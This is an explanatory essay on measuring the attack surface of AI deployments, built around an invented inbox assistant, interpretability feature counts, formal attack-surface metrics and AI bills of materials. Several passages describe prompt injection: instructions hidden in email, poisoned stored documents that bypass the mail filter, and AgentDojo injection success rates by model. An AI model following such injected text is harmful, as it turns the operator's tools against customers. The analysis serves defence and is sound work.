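# How to Count Components When Estimating the Attack Surface of AI Deployments

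## What counts as a component, and why the count is disputed

The attack surface of a computer system is the set of parts through which an attacker can send data in, get data out or cause an effect. Security analysts estimate its size to compare designs and to decide where defence is worth the money. They start by listing the system's components, which are the parts the analysis treats as units, each with its own inputs, outputs and ways of failing. This list is fairly easy to write for ordinary software, since programmers build such systems from named pieces.

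The language model in an AI deployment computes its output from billions of numbers set by a training process rather than chosen by programmers. An analyst can count the whole model as one component and test its behaviour without examining its inner workings. The analyst can also count each number, or count the meaningful patterns that researchers have found in the model's internal activity. For a large model, these methods give counts from one to tens of billions, and people who work on AI risk disagree about which to use.

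The choice of what to count as a component matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers make them for aircraft and nuclear reactors. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to advanced AI, where the developer has to show that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer might argue that the system is incapable of causing one, that the controls around it are strong enough, that it is trustworthy despite being capable, or (for much more powerful systems) that credible AI advisers vouch for it. An argument from controls can treat the model as a single component surrounded by others, while an argument from trustworthiness may have to examine the parts inside it. Either way, the developer has to decide what the components are before making the argument.

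### The inbox assistant

An invented deployment, the inbox assistant, illustrates the difference. A company gives one 70-billion-parameter language model access to its shared inbox. The model reads the mail, retrieves documents, sends replies and edits the customer database. A filter that the company built on the same base model screens incoming mail first and holds back anything suspicious.

The company's engineers would probably draw this as seven parts: the main model, the filter, the connection that fetches mail, the document search, the tool that sends mail, the tool that edits the database, and the program that passes text between them. Only two of the seven are AI models. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to find out how people distinguish models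 from systems. They found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but only 43 of an AI model, many of them vague about the boundary. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters plus an architecture (the plan of the calculations that use them), and that a system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The company's stored documents are outside the model under that definition, even though they shape what it writes.

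Courts have already had to deal with this boundary. In the AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues recount, a Chinese court blamed the developers of a chat application for obscene output, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because it found that system-level components had elicited the output. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, told regulators that its matching algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of face data.

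The count of seven is still a convention. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) points out that what counts as a component depends on how much of the system the observer can see and how finely they divide it. In its example of a content moderation service, an outside auditor sees one component, while someone with internal access finds a model, filters on its output, review queues and layers of customisation. The inbox assistant's filter might well divide into several components too. The paper also counts system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and user preferences as components, which would make seven too low. Treating the whole application as one component does not help much, because the auditor can then observe the outcomes but not explain them. The inbox assistant at least has a fixed set of tools, but an agent that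 picks its tools while it runs, as Neumann and Singh expect many to do, would have different components from one task to the next.

Counting parameters takes less judgement. The main model has 70 billion, which anyone with the model file can check. The filter adds almost nothing to the total if it shares the main model's stored parameters, but another 70 billion if the company trained a separate copy. The parts list shows the two models as separate boxes but doesn't show that they have a common origin. An email that fools one may fool the other for the same reason.

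### Parameters, activations, features and circuits

A parameter, or weight, is a number that is set during training and stays fixed in the finished model. When an email arrives, the model converts the text into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which combines them using its own parameters. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from email to email.

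A single parameter has no function that an analyst could name. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) starts from the premise that a network's parameters form one vector with no obvious decomposition into parts. Its method looks for larger pieces, called "parameter components", that add up to the network's full set of parameters. As few of these components as possible should be needed for any one input. So even researchers who work directly on parameters do not use the individual parameter as their unit.

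Most attempts to find meaningful parts start from activations instead. Anthropic (2025) describes features as interpretable building blocks that a model uses in its computations, and circuits as the processes by which features interact to produce an output. The inbox assistant's model might have one feature that activates when an email threatens legal action, and another for messages whose sender claims to be a manager. A circuit might connect the manager feature to the model's tendency to comply.

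*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things that researchers mean by "feature": individual neurons (the network's basic computing units), directions in the space of activations, entries in a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit. The paper attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. The dictionary entry is now the dominant meaning, and published counts are based on it.

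Those counts come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to represent a model's activations as a small number of active entries from a large dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the width of the dictionary, which researchers choose before training, from the number of features in the layer, which is unknown. A layer can store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. In that case, a dictionary no wider than the layer has too few entries to give every feature its own.

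Studies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, illustrate how much the count depends on the chosen dictionary size. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) trains dictionaries of 4,096 entries, the same as the width of the layer. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) uses a dictionary for layer 19 made by the interpretability company Goodfire. It is 16 times as wide as the layer, and on average 91 of its entries are active per input. *Llama Scope* (2024) trains dictionaries 8 and 32 times as wide as the layer at each of 128 positions in the model.

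Models the size of the inbox assistant's offer less to compare. The team that used 4,096 entries on the small model used 8,192 per layer on Llama 3.1 70B. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary that Goodfire's researchers released for that closely related model. According to Goodfire's page for the release, the dictionary covers only layer 50, with about 121 entries active at a time. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such dictionaries, has a page for entry number 65,411.

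| Model | Work | Where in the model | Entries in each dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* | every layer | 4,096 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | *Llama Scope* | 128 positions | 32,768 or 131,072 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* | layer 19 | 65,536 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* | every layer | 8,192 |
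| Llama 3.3 70B | McGrath and colleagues | layer 50 | more than 65,000 |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, the largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest, though the model's size doesn't change. The same problem affects counts for the inbox assistant. If its model has 80 layers, as 70-billion-parameter Llama models do, dictionaries of 8,192 entries per layer would give about 655,000 features. The widest *Llama Scope* setting, with a dictionary 32 times the layer's width at each of four positions in every layer, would give about 84 million. Both totals probably count some features more than once, because a pattern can persist from one layer to the next.

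*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives reasons to doubt researchers' hope that the count would settle once the dictionary was large enough. Features split as the dictionary grows. One small dictionary had a single feature for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, that feature became three, for the letters, the digits and encoded ordinary text, and neither version is obviously the right one.

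The count also depends on the dictionary's purpose. McGrath and colleagues report that narrower dictionaries work better for steering a model (turning a feature up or down to change the output), whereas wider ones are likely to suit classification. Before release, they removed about 3.5% of the features from their 70-billion-parameter dictionary and about 30% from their 8-billion-parameter one, because those features were harmful or never became active. An attack could also work through something that has no entry, since they say their dictionaries capture only a fraction of the model's computation.

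Another option is to count neurons, whose number the architecture fixes. The usual objection is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and used this finding to build a method for tracing circuits. Counting neurons would remove the arbitrary choice of dictionary size, but the right unit would still be in dispute. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) presents evidence that some of the units with a causal effect on behaviour are combinations of two vectors, one for a role and one for whatever fills it. In an email, "sender" could be a role and a particular supplier its filler. If models work this way, neither a list of neurons nor a list of single features is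 quite the right inventory.

### The 2024 exchange

The question of what to count came up in a 2024 forum argument about safety cases. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote on *Buck's Shortform* that safety engineering might be a bad model for AI. He argued, in part, that safety engineers mostly face extremely complicated systems and use methods meant to manage that complexity, whereas AI deployments are "fairly simple systems" whose parts are hard to understand. He thought information security was a bad analogy too, partly because it is also mostly about managing complexity.

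Adam Scholl, whose side of the thread appears in *All of Adam Scholl's Comments + Replies*, did not see what was simple about AI deployments and answered that airplanes seemed to have "a much simpler fail surface". Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at Redwood, then explained that the software around the AI would probably be simple, while the AI components themselves would probably be black boxes. An airplane has a huge number of parts that engineers can understand and test, and the main problem is getting failure rates low enough under realistic conditions. An AI deployment might look more like a single black box with some tools attached, and the failures that concern Greenblatt are mostly inside the box. He thought securing such a deployment was closer to guarding against insider threats, the risk that trusted staff abuse their access.

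Scholl was still unconvinced, and thought the size of the fail surface depends on the complexity of things like how stable an AI's goals are and how easily people can detect ill intent, which are far more complicated than airplane parts.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt are counting parts here, and Scholl is counting ways of failing, so both can be right about the inbox assistant. It has seven parts, but one of them, the main model, can send a contract to the wrong customer, invent a discount, delete a record it should have updated, or follow an instruction that a stranger hid in an email. No engineer could promise that this list is complete. According to *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, high-reliability engineering begins with an exact understanding of what the thing should do in every situation. The database tool can have a specification like that. The closest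 the main model gets is about "Deal sensibly with the company's mail", which is too vague to give a definite list of the ways it can fail.

Greenblatt's point about the surrounding software was a prediction, and it has held up only in part. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes the software around deployed models as a substantial supply chain of its own, made up of servers that run the models, platforms that coordinate their work, stores of data and credentials, and gateways to many model providers. Much of this software is new, and some of it runs without authentication. One box on the inbox assistant's diagram, the program that passes text around, could easily stand for a dozen such products. But these are mostly ordinary programs with ordinary faults, which engineers can read and repair. Their number weakens the claim that the system is simple, but not the claim that the model is the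 part nobody understands.

### Accidents, attacks and ways in

A third quantity, the number of ways in, hardly appears in this exchange, although it is the closest to an attack surface. It matters because attackers cause failures deliberately. Suppose the inbox assistant mishandles one ordinary email in a million. That may be a tolerable accident rate, and the company can estimate it by running the assistant on old mail. But instead of sending emails at random, an attacker searches for one that works and then sends it as often as is useful. The best-known attack of this kind is prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in a model's input and the model follows it as if it were an instruction.

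An analyst has to specify the attacker before listing the entry points. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) recommends mapping entry points separately for different adversaries, such as a member of the public, an insider or a supplier. The map covers conventional targets such as credentials and software dependencies, as well as everything the model reads, including emails, retrieved documents and tool output. It should also include indirect pathways, where an attacker leaves content that the model reads later. A stranger's email to the inbox assistant goes through the filter. A customer's attachment that ends up in the document store may reach the main model weeks later without going through the filter, because the filter screens only incoming mail. An insider can edit the stored documents directly. Formal attack-surface metrics also weigh the harm each entry point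 allows against the effort needed to use it.

The number of parts in a system, the number of ways it can fail and the number of ways an attacker can get in do not necessarily rise and fall together. If the engineers merge the mail tool and the database tool into one program, the inbox assistant drops from seven parts to six but is no safer. If they let the model read web pages through the existing document search, the diagram stays the same, but anyone who can publish a web page gains a way to attack the assistant. The filter was meant to reduce the number of successful attacks, yet adding it increased the number of parts.

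### Four tests for a useful count

None of this makes counting pointless, but a bare number of components says little about risk. A useful count has to pass four tests.

1. Analysts can carry it out. Two competent people working separately should reach roughly the same answer in a reasonable time. The parameter count does well here. A count of system parts needs agreement on how finely to divide the system, and a count of features needs agreement on a method and a dictionary size.

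2. It predicts failures. Other things being equal, deployments with a higher count should suffer more failures or more successful attacks, or the count should at least show where these will occur. Whether any of the counts does this is a matter for evidence, and a count that is easy to make may still fail.

3. An engineer can see from it what to change. Knowing that the assistant can both read strangers' mail and send mail of its own, the company might require a person to approve messages to new addresses. A list of features might point to one that engineers could monitor or suppress. It is hard to think of a repair that starts from the number 70 billion.

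4. It supports an argument about risk. A safety case for the inbox assistant would need to reach a claim such as "an email from outside will not cause the assistant to send out customer records", with evidence at each step. The parts list gets that argument as far as the main model, which reads the email and decides what to do. From there the developer needs either good evidence about how the model behaves when someone is trying to mislead it, or a description of its insides that is complete enough to rule the failure out.

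## Formal definitions of what an attacker can reach

In 2003, Michael Howard of Microsoft wanted a way to tell whether a new version of Windows was more secure than the one before. He counted opportunities for attack, meaning features of a running system that attackers had often used, such as open network connections and guest accounts. Counting known bugs would not have been enough, because an attacker may use a bug that nobody has found yet. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, extended his list from 17 types of feature to 20 and set out a weight for each.

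Every instance of a feature adds its weight to a total. An open socket (a network connection on which a program is listening) adds 1.0. A named pipe, another kind of connection, adds only 0.8 because outsiders generally can't reach it over the internet. A service (a program that runs in the background) adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if Windows starts it by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights, so one service can add up to 2.1.

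Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server installed scored 598.3. After the researchers applied Microsoft's security checklist, which involves disabling services and removing unnecessary accounts, the score fell to 395.4. Doing the same to Windows 2000 lowered its score from 342.2 to 305.1. Systems locked down in this way escaped the Code Red worm, which is consistent with their lower scores. This is weak support, because Howard had picked the features by looking at past attacks on Windows.

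Howard and colleagues were wary of the total. It adds different units, such as sockets and user accounts, so a system with many open sockets and few accounts can score the same as one with few sockets and many accounts, although an attacker would break into them differently. They preferred to compare one type of feature at a time, between versions of the same system, and thought it would be "a big mistake" to compare Windows with Linux, because the two have different features and face different threats. A score of this kind could help the company behind the inbox assistant decide whether next month's version is more exposed than this month's, but it couldn't show whether the assistant is safer than another company's booking agent.

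### Entry points and exit points

Howard's list came from an expert's knowledge of Windows and its history, and most programs have no such list. *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007) replaced Howard's list with a definition that an analyst can apply to any program.

They model a program as a machine that takes inputs, changes its internal state and produces outputs. Its actions are the routines in its code, which they call methods. The program's surroundings consist of an attacker, other systems, and a data store that all of them share. A method is a direct entry point if it receives data directly from these surroundings. This can happen when the attacker or another system calls the method, or when the method reads from the shared store or calls another system and gets an answer back.

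A routine is an indirect entry point if it receives outside data from another entry point. Suppose a web server has a routine that accepts a user's login details and passes them to a second routine, which checks the password. The first routine is a direct entry point and the second is an indirect one. The definition is recursive, so a third routine that gets data from the password checker is also an indirect entry point. Exit points are defined in the same way, but for data leaving the system. A routine that writes to a log file is a direct exit point, and a routine that supplies the text is an indirect one.

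Attackers also need a way to connect to the program, so the model includes the program's channels, such as sockets and pipes. It also includes untrusted data items, which are files, cookies, database records and other stored data that both the attacker and the program can access between runs. The attack surface is then three lists: the entry and exit points, the channels, and the untrusted data items.

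Under this definition, one system has a larger attack surface than another only if its lists contain everything in the other's lists and at least one more item. Manadhata and colleagues prove that the larger surface then allows more potential attacks, everything else being equal. This holds because every sequence of actions that was possible before remains possible, and the extra routine makes at least one new sequence possible. They also prove that when two systems have the same lists, but an item in one does more damage or takes less effort to use, that system allows at least all of the other's potential attacks.

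A potential attack, however, is any sequence of actions that includes an input or output of the system. By this definition, a customer who logs in and reads her own messages has carried out a potential attack. The theorem would hold even for two programs with no bugs, so it is about opportunities and doesn't show how many of them would succeed. It also can't be used to rank two systems if each has a routine that the other lacks.

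### Damage divided by effort

Some items on the three lists matter more than others, so Manadhata and colleagues give each one a damage potential-effort ratio, which is the harm an attacker can do with it divided by the effort of reaching it. For a routine, they estimate the damage from its privileges and the effort from the access rights an attacker needs first. A routine that runs with full control of the machine and accepts data from anyone gets a high ratio. For channels, the damage depends on the protocol. For stored data, it depends on the type of item, since a file can hold executable code and a Windows registry entry can't. The analyst ranks the levels and assigns numbers to them.

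Adding up the ratios on each list gives three totals, for routines, channels and data. Manadhata and colleagues compare this to a standard risk calculation, which multiplies the probability of each bad event by its consequences and adds up the results. The ratio stands in for the consequences. The probability would be the chance that a given routine has an exploitable flaw. Because this is hard to estimate, they set it to 1 throughout, which assumes that every routine is exploitable. They reason that a routine with no known flaw may have one that somebody finds later.

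This assumption is pessimistic for a well-tested mail server but closer to normal practice for language models. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

Manadhata and colleagues tried the method on two programs for transferring files (FTP) and two for serving email (IMAP).

| Program | Lines of code | Routines | Channels | Data |
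|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD | 28,000 | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD | 26,000 | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |
| Courier-IMAP | 33,000 | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus | 34,000 | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |

ProFTPD does better on routines, Wu-FTPD does slightly better on data, and they tie on channels. ProFTPD is therefore the better choice for someone worried about an attacker taking control of the machine, and Wu-FTPD for someone worried mainly about the stored files. In both pairs, the program with slightly more code has the lower total for routines. Two pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but the totals aren't a proxy for size.

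The theorem doesn't cover these comparisons, because neither program's list of routines contains the other's. The conclusion about ProFTPD therefore depends on the numbers that the researchers assigned to privileges and access rights, using their knowledge of the two programs and of Unix security. They also measured only the direct entry and exit points, having found no tool that could identify the indirect ones in the source code.

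The researchers did check parts of the method by surveying 20 experienced Linux administrators. A majority agreed with the choice of routines, channels and data, and with using the ratio to indicate how likely attackers are to use each one. The survey was inconclusive on whether protocols and data types indicate damage. They then analysed 110 Microsoft security bulletins and found that all six attributes behind the ratios were related to Microsoft's severity ratings in the expected direction.

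Neither check shows that a program with a higher total suffers more attacks. Manadhata and colleagues say they did not validate specific results such as the FTP scores, and they left the comparison with real attacks for later work. As anecdotal support, they cite the ProFTPD project's claim on its own website that its design is more secure than Wu-FTPD's, but most software projects would make a similar claim about themselves.

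### A thousand small openings and one large one

Manadhata and colleagues point out an awkward case for their own measure. Suppose system A has 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, and system B has one entry point with a ratio of 999. A's total is 1,000 and B's is 999, so A counts as less secure. But most people would rather run A, because a successful attack on it does little harm.

Manadhata and colleagues attribute the problem to extreme events, whose consequences are far greater than those of the other events in the sum. Risk analysts have a separate technique for such events, the partitioned multiobjective risk method. Manadhata and colleagues did not adopt it because they meant their metric for similar systems, with comparable lists and ratios, and did not expect such systems to have an entry point like B's.

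That was reasonable for two FTP servers, but a language model with broad permissions looks a lot like system B. Before the inbox assistant, the company might have used dozens of small programs for the same work, such as a web form for changing an address, a script that sent invoices, and another that filed attachments. Each accepted outside data and could do one thing. The assistant replaces them with a few entry points, each leading to a model that can do all of these jobs. The sum could easily fall after the switch while the worst single attack became much more serious. The company would also be comparing two very different systems, which both groups of researchers warned against.

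A partial remedy is to report the largest ratio next to the total. In the example, the largest ratio is 1 for system A and 999 for system B, so readers would not pick the wrong system.

### A score for the inbox assistant

The calculation for the inbox assistant needs invented values, and it covers only the entry points, not the separate totals for channels and stored data. Text can reach the main model by three routes: incoming mail, a staff chat window, and stored documents that the search retrieves. Employees type instructions into the chat window, and the text-passing program hands them to the model.

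The model can send mail and edit the customer database no matter how the text arrived, so the damage is 5 on every route. The effort is 1 for incoming mail, since anybody can send an email. It is 4 for staff chat, which requires an employee's login, and 3 for retrieved documents, because an outsider has to get a file into the store and then wait for a search to retrieve it. If the company takes away the model's permission to write to the database, the damage falls to 3, as shown in the last column of the table.

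| Route | Effort | Ratio with damage 5 | Ratio with damage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail | 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| Staff chat | 4 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Retrieved documents | 3 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 7.92 | 4.75 |

Removing write access lowers the total by 40%, while closing the staff chat would lower it by only 16%, to 6.67. This gives the company a reason to look at permissions first, though the ranking depends on the invented numbers. If losing write access had cut the damage only from 5 to 4.5, the total would have been 7.13, and closing the chat would have looked like the better fix.

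The damage value of 5 departs from the original method. Manadhata and colleagues base the damage value on the privileges of the routine that receives the data, because an attacker who exploits a bug in a routine gains its privileges. The routine that fetches the assistant's mail can do very little, so a strict reading of their method would give the most dangerous route a low score. But in a prompt injection, the fetching routine works as intended and the attacker gains the use of whatever tools the model has, so the damage value has to come from the model's permissions.

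The filter on incoming mail is hard to account for, for a related reason. This method defines effort as the work of acquiring access rights, and a stranger needs no extra rights to get an email past a filter. An analyst could still raise the effort for mail from 1 to 2, which would lower the original total to 5.42. But the 2 would be a guess about how hard the filter is to fool, and only testing could support it.

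The calculation doesn't include the main model's 70 billion parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters and the same permissions would also score 7.92. The formal definition could cover the parameters only as a stored file that the system reads when it starts. If an outsider such as a supplier can alter that file, it counts as one untrusted data item, however many parameters it contains.

### No stopping place inside the network

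Manadhata and colleagues wrote about servers, so applying their definition to the inside of a neural network extends their work. The definition of indirect entry points makes this extension problematic. When a stranger's email reaches the main model, each layer receives outside data through the layer before it, so each layer qualifies as an indirect entry point. Each is also an indirect exit point, since its output contributes to the reply.

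The definition doesn't say to stop at layers either. A layer consists of smaller calculations, which consist of multiplications that each use one parameter. For a model with 80 layers, an analyst can follow the definition and add one entry point to the list by treating the whole network as a single routine, 80 by treating each layer as a routine, or billions by treating each multiplication as a routine.

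This problem doesn't arise in ordinary programs because programmers have already divided them into named routines, many of which never handle outside data. The definition picks out the routines that do, so an engineer knows where to look. In a neural network, practically every step depends on the input, so the definition picks out nearly the whole network.

Under the formal definition, the chain from an email continues through a model's layers even though they receive only numbers derived from the text, because each step need only share some item of data with the step before. The informal version describes a routine passing on the same item of data that it received, and on that reading the chain would break once the model had turned the text into something else. The problem with this narrower reading is that it would also exempt routines in ordinary software that work on a decoded or decompressed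 copy of an attacker's file.

The choice greatly affects the score. Suppose every layer counts as an entry point with damage 5 and effort 1, where effort is measured along the easiest route to the layer. The model's 80 layers would add 400 to the inbox assistant's total of 7.92. A smaller model with 32 layers would add only 160, even though a stranger's email could trigger the same actions with either model.

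A sensible rule would be to stop dividing a system into components where access rights stop changing. An outsider can send input to layer 40 only through the layers before it, and no layer has its own permissions, so the model would count as one component. Someone who can edit the stored parameters or the activations directly is a different kind of attacker, so the analyst needs a separate list of components for them. This rule seems right for estimating what an outsider can reach, but it is the analyst's addition and not part of the formal definition.

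### Official definitions and bills of materials

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves the same choice open in its glossary, which defines an *attack surface* as a set of points on the boundary of a system, a component or an environment. If an analyst drew the boundary around the inbox assistant, the points would include the mailbox and the chat window. If the boundary enclosed only the main model, they would be the text going in and the text coming out. An analyst could even draw a boundary around a single layer. The definition can be applied only after someone has chosen a boundary, which is the hard part for an AI model.

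Researchers often don't state where they draw the boundary of the attack surface. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works that use the term, from a search that ended in mid-2016. Of these, 459 (71%) neither defined it nor cited a definition. The 48 works that did define it gave 48 different definitions. Some resemble the one from Manadhata and colleagues. Others equate the surface with the vulnerabilities that an attacker can reach, so a flawless system has no attack surface, and a few equate it with defences such as firewalls. The inbox assistant's filter would be part of the surface under the first approach, part of it only if flawed under the second, and most of it under the third. Only three works applied the term to individual functions or lines of code, so there is little precedent for applying it to individual calculations in a network.

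Software inventories give a firmer answer about where to stop counting. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so a company can quickly check whether it uses one with a newly discovered flaw. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with 17 partner organisations, describes components as having subcomponents, which may have subcomponents of their own.

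Components that a company builds itself must be independent units that it can track separately. A layer of a neural network does not qualify, because nobody releases, updates or replaces it separately from the rest of the model.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) applied the idea to AI in voluntary guidance from May 2026. Each model gets an entry with its name, version, producer and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file of weights. Changing a single parameter would change the hash, so the entry identifies all 70 billion parameters without listing them. The guidance mentions the number of parameters only as an example of a descriptive property, along with the architecture. Common inventory formats take the same approach. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes how CycloneDX files represent the model as a component with its licence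 and documentation attached. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) sets out a profile for the SPDX format that records a model's origin, architecture, training and known risks.

Such an inventory improves on the engineers' seven-box diagram in one respect, because it would show that the filter and the main model share a base model. Under the G7 guidance, a model's entry should give its lineage, including the earlier model that a developer adapted to make it.

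The guidance also calls for data flows, including where data enters and leaves and which outside services the system uses. This covers much of what an analyst needs to list entry points. It doesn't call for a system's level of autonomy. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered including this and recognised that it could help in judging how much harm a compromise might do, but decided against a separate element. Changing what the model could do without asking anyone accounted for the difference between 7.92 and 4.75 in the inbox assistant's score.

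### Measures for agents

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, define an agent's attack surface as the number of risky tools visible to it at a given step. Tools that only read or search don't count. In a weighted version, a medium-risk tool, whose effects are reversible, counts 1, and a high-risk tool, which does something irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as deleting a file or sending an email, counts 4. They say they chose 4 because it is the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step outweigh two medium-risk ones, but 3 would also do that. They report that 3 or 5 gives the same results if they adjust another setting to compensate.

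The inbox assistant has two risky tools. Sending mail counts 4. Editing the database counts 1 if the company can undo the edits, or 4 if the tool can permanently delete records, so the weighted surface is 5 or 8. Making the database read-only reduces it to 4. The weighted surface can also change while the assistant is working. For example, an agent that only has to summarise an email doesn't need a tool for sending one. Iyer and Babu's method hides risky tools until the task requires them and a trusted source has authorised their use. In their tests, this stopped injected text from triggering the hidden tools, but the protection failed when the text could forge the authorisation.

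This measure counts what the model can do and ignores who can write to it, which is nearly the reverse of the route calculation. For example, opening the document search to web pages would leave the count of risky tools at two, so a company would want both numbers.

Dehghantanha's survey proposes a graph measure called "privilege escalation distance", which is the smallest number of steps from any untrusted input to any privileged action on a diagram of how the system's parts can influence each other. A longer distance means more barriers in the attacker's way. In the inbox assistant, a stranger's email takes four steps, passing through the mail connection, the filter and the main model to reach the mail tool. A malicious stored document takes only three, passing through the document search and the model to reach the tool. The distance is therefore 3. Adding another filter to incoming mail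 would leave it at 3, which correctly suggests that the documents are the neglected route.

Dehghantanha treats the model as a black box, and the measure depends on that choice. Drawing the model as a chain of 80 layers wouldn't change what an attacker can achieve, but it would lengthen the shortest path from 3 steps to 82, so the assistant would appear to have dozens of extra barriers. The same redrawing added 400 to the summed ratios and made the assistant look far more dangerous.

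Counting steps can also make a malicious instruction look more remote from an action than it is. An agent might read the instruction, save it in a note at step 6 and open the note at step 24, just before it sends an email. The instruction looks remote by step count, but the saved note links it directly to the email. In *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, Hossain and Haldar (2026) used logs of agents at work to build a graph that includes such links, and compared the shortest path through it with the number of steps.

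The study used 360 runs of AgentDojo, a test suite for prompt injection, with four models that are now fairly old. In 96.9% of 454 pairs of an injected instruction and a sensitive action, the path through the graph was shorter than the step count, with a median difference of 9. The path could not have been longer, because adding links to a graph cannot lengthen the shortest path, so the main finding is the size of the difference. That size depends on which links are included. When the researchers removed the link between each tool call and its own result, which are arguably one event, the median difference fell to 3. In a set of banking tasks, where the runs were shorter and the agents had no notes to save, only 33.8% of pairs showed any difference.

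After Hossain and Haldar controlled for step count, attack type and model, the difference did not predict which attacks would succeed. They could test this only on the two OpenAI models, because attacks on the two Anthropic models almost never worked. The success rate was 68.9% against GPT-4o, 50.0% against GPT-4o mini, 1.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and zero against Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four models had the same tools and faced the same six injection tasks, so a score computed from routes and permissions would have been the same for all four. Tailoring the attack text to each model might have narrowed the gap in success rates, but Hossain and Haldar did not test that.

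## Observed vulnerabilities in software and deployed AI systems

A useful count of components should predict failures, and ordinary software has a long enough record of failures to test this. Public databases list known vulnerabilities in widely used programs, usually under a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and each repair shows which files a developer changed. Researchers can then check whether those files were longer, more complicated or more exposed than the rest.

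### Lines of code and cyclomatic complexity

The simplest measure of a program is its number of lines of code. Cyclomatic complexity, another old standard, counts the independent paths through a program, where each new path includes at least one step the others lack. A routine that runs straight from start to finish scores 1, and every yes-or-no decision adds 1. If the inbox assistant's database tool checks whether a customer exists and then whether the new address is complete, it scores 3. Programmers expect more mistakes in long and complicated code because it is harder to understand and test.

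Shin, Meneely and colleagues, in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (2011), tested this expectation on the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux, each with over two million lines of code. They called a file vulnerable if developers had repaired a vulnerability in it after release, and neutral if nobody had found one, so some neutral files probably had vulnerabilities too. They compared the two groups on 28 metrics of code complexity, how much and how often the code had changed, and the working relationships among its developers. In both projects, 24 of the 28 metrics separated vulnerable files from neutral ones.

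Models that combined all three types of metric found over 80% of the known vulnerable files and wrongly flagged fewer than 25% of the neutral ones. Less than 1.4% of the files were vulnerable, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. In a project of 10,000 files with 140 vulnerable ones, a model with exactly those rates would catch 112 of them and flag 2,465 neutral files, so only about one flagged file in 23 would have a known flaw. An inspector using the models would still have at least 71% fewer files to read than one who picked files at random. The reduction in lines of code was smaller, at least 28%, because the flagged files were longer than average.

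Shin and Williams, in *Can Fault Prediction Models and Metrics be Used for Vulnerability Prediction?*, trained one model on Firefox's ordinary bugs and another on its vulnerabilities. Both models found over 90% of the vulnerable files, but only 9% of the files they flagged were vulnerable, compared with 3% of files picked at random. The two models performed about equally well, which suggests that their metrics show where programmers make mistakes of any kind, rather than specifically those an attacker could use.

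Results for Windows Vista had the opposite weakness. Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, studied more than 40 million lines of code but had only 66 recorded vulnerabilities. They measured how closely various metrics tracked the number of vulnerabilities in each binary (a compiled program file), on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Lines of code scored 0.281 and total cyclomatic complexity 0.276. The number of times engineers had edited the code scored slightly higher, at 0.292.

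They then trained prediction models on two-thirds of the binaries and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. The best median precision was 0.667, so two out of three flagged binaries were vulnerable. But the best median recall was about 0.2, so the models missed four out of five vulnerable binaries. Flagging more files usually helps a model find more of the vulnerable ones but also produces more false alarms, so the contrast with Firefox may have little to do with the programs themselves.

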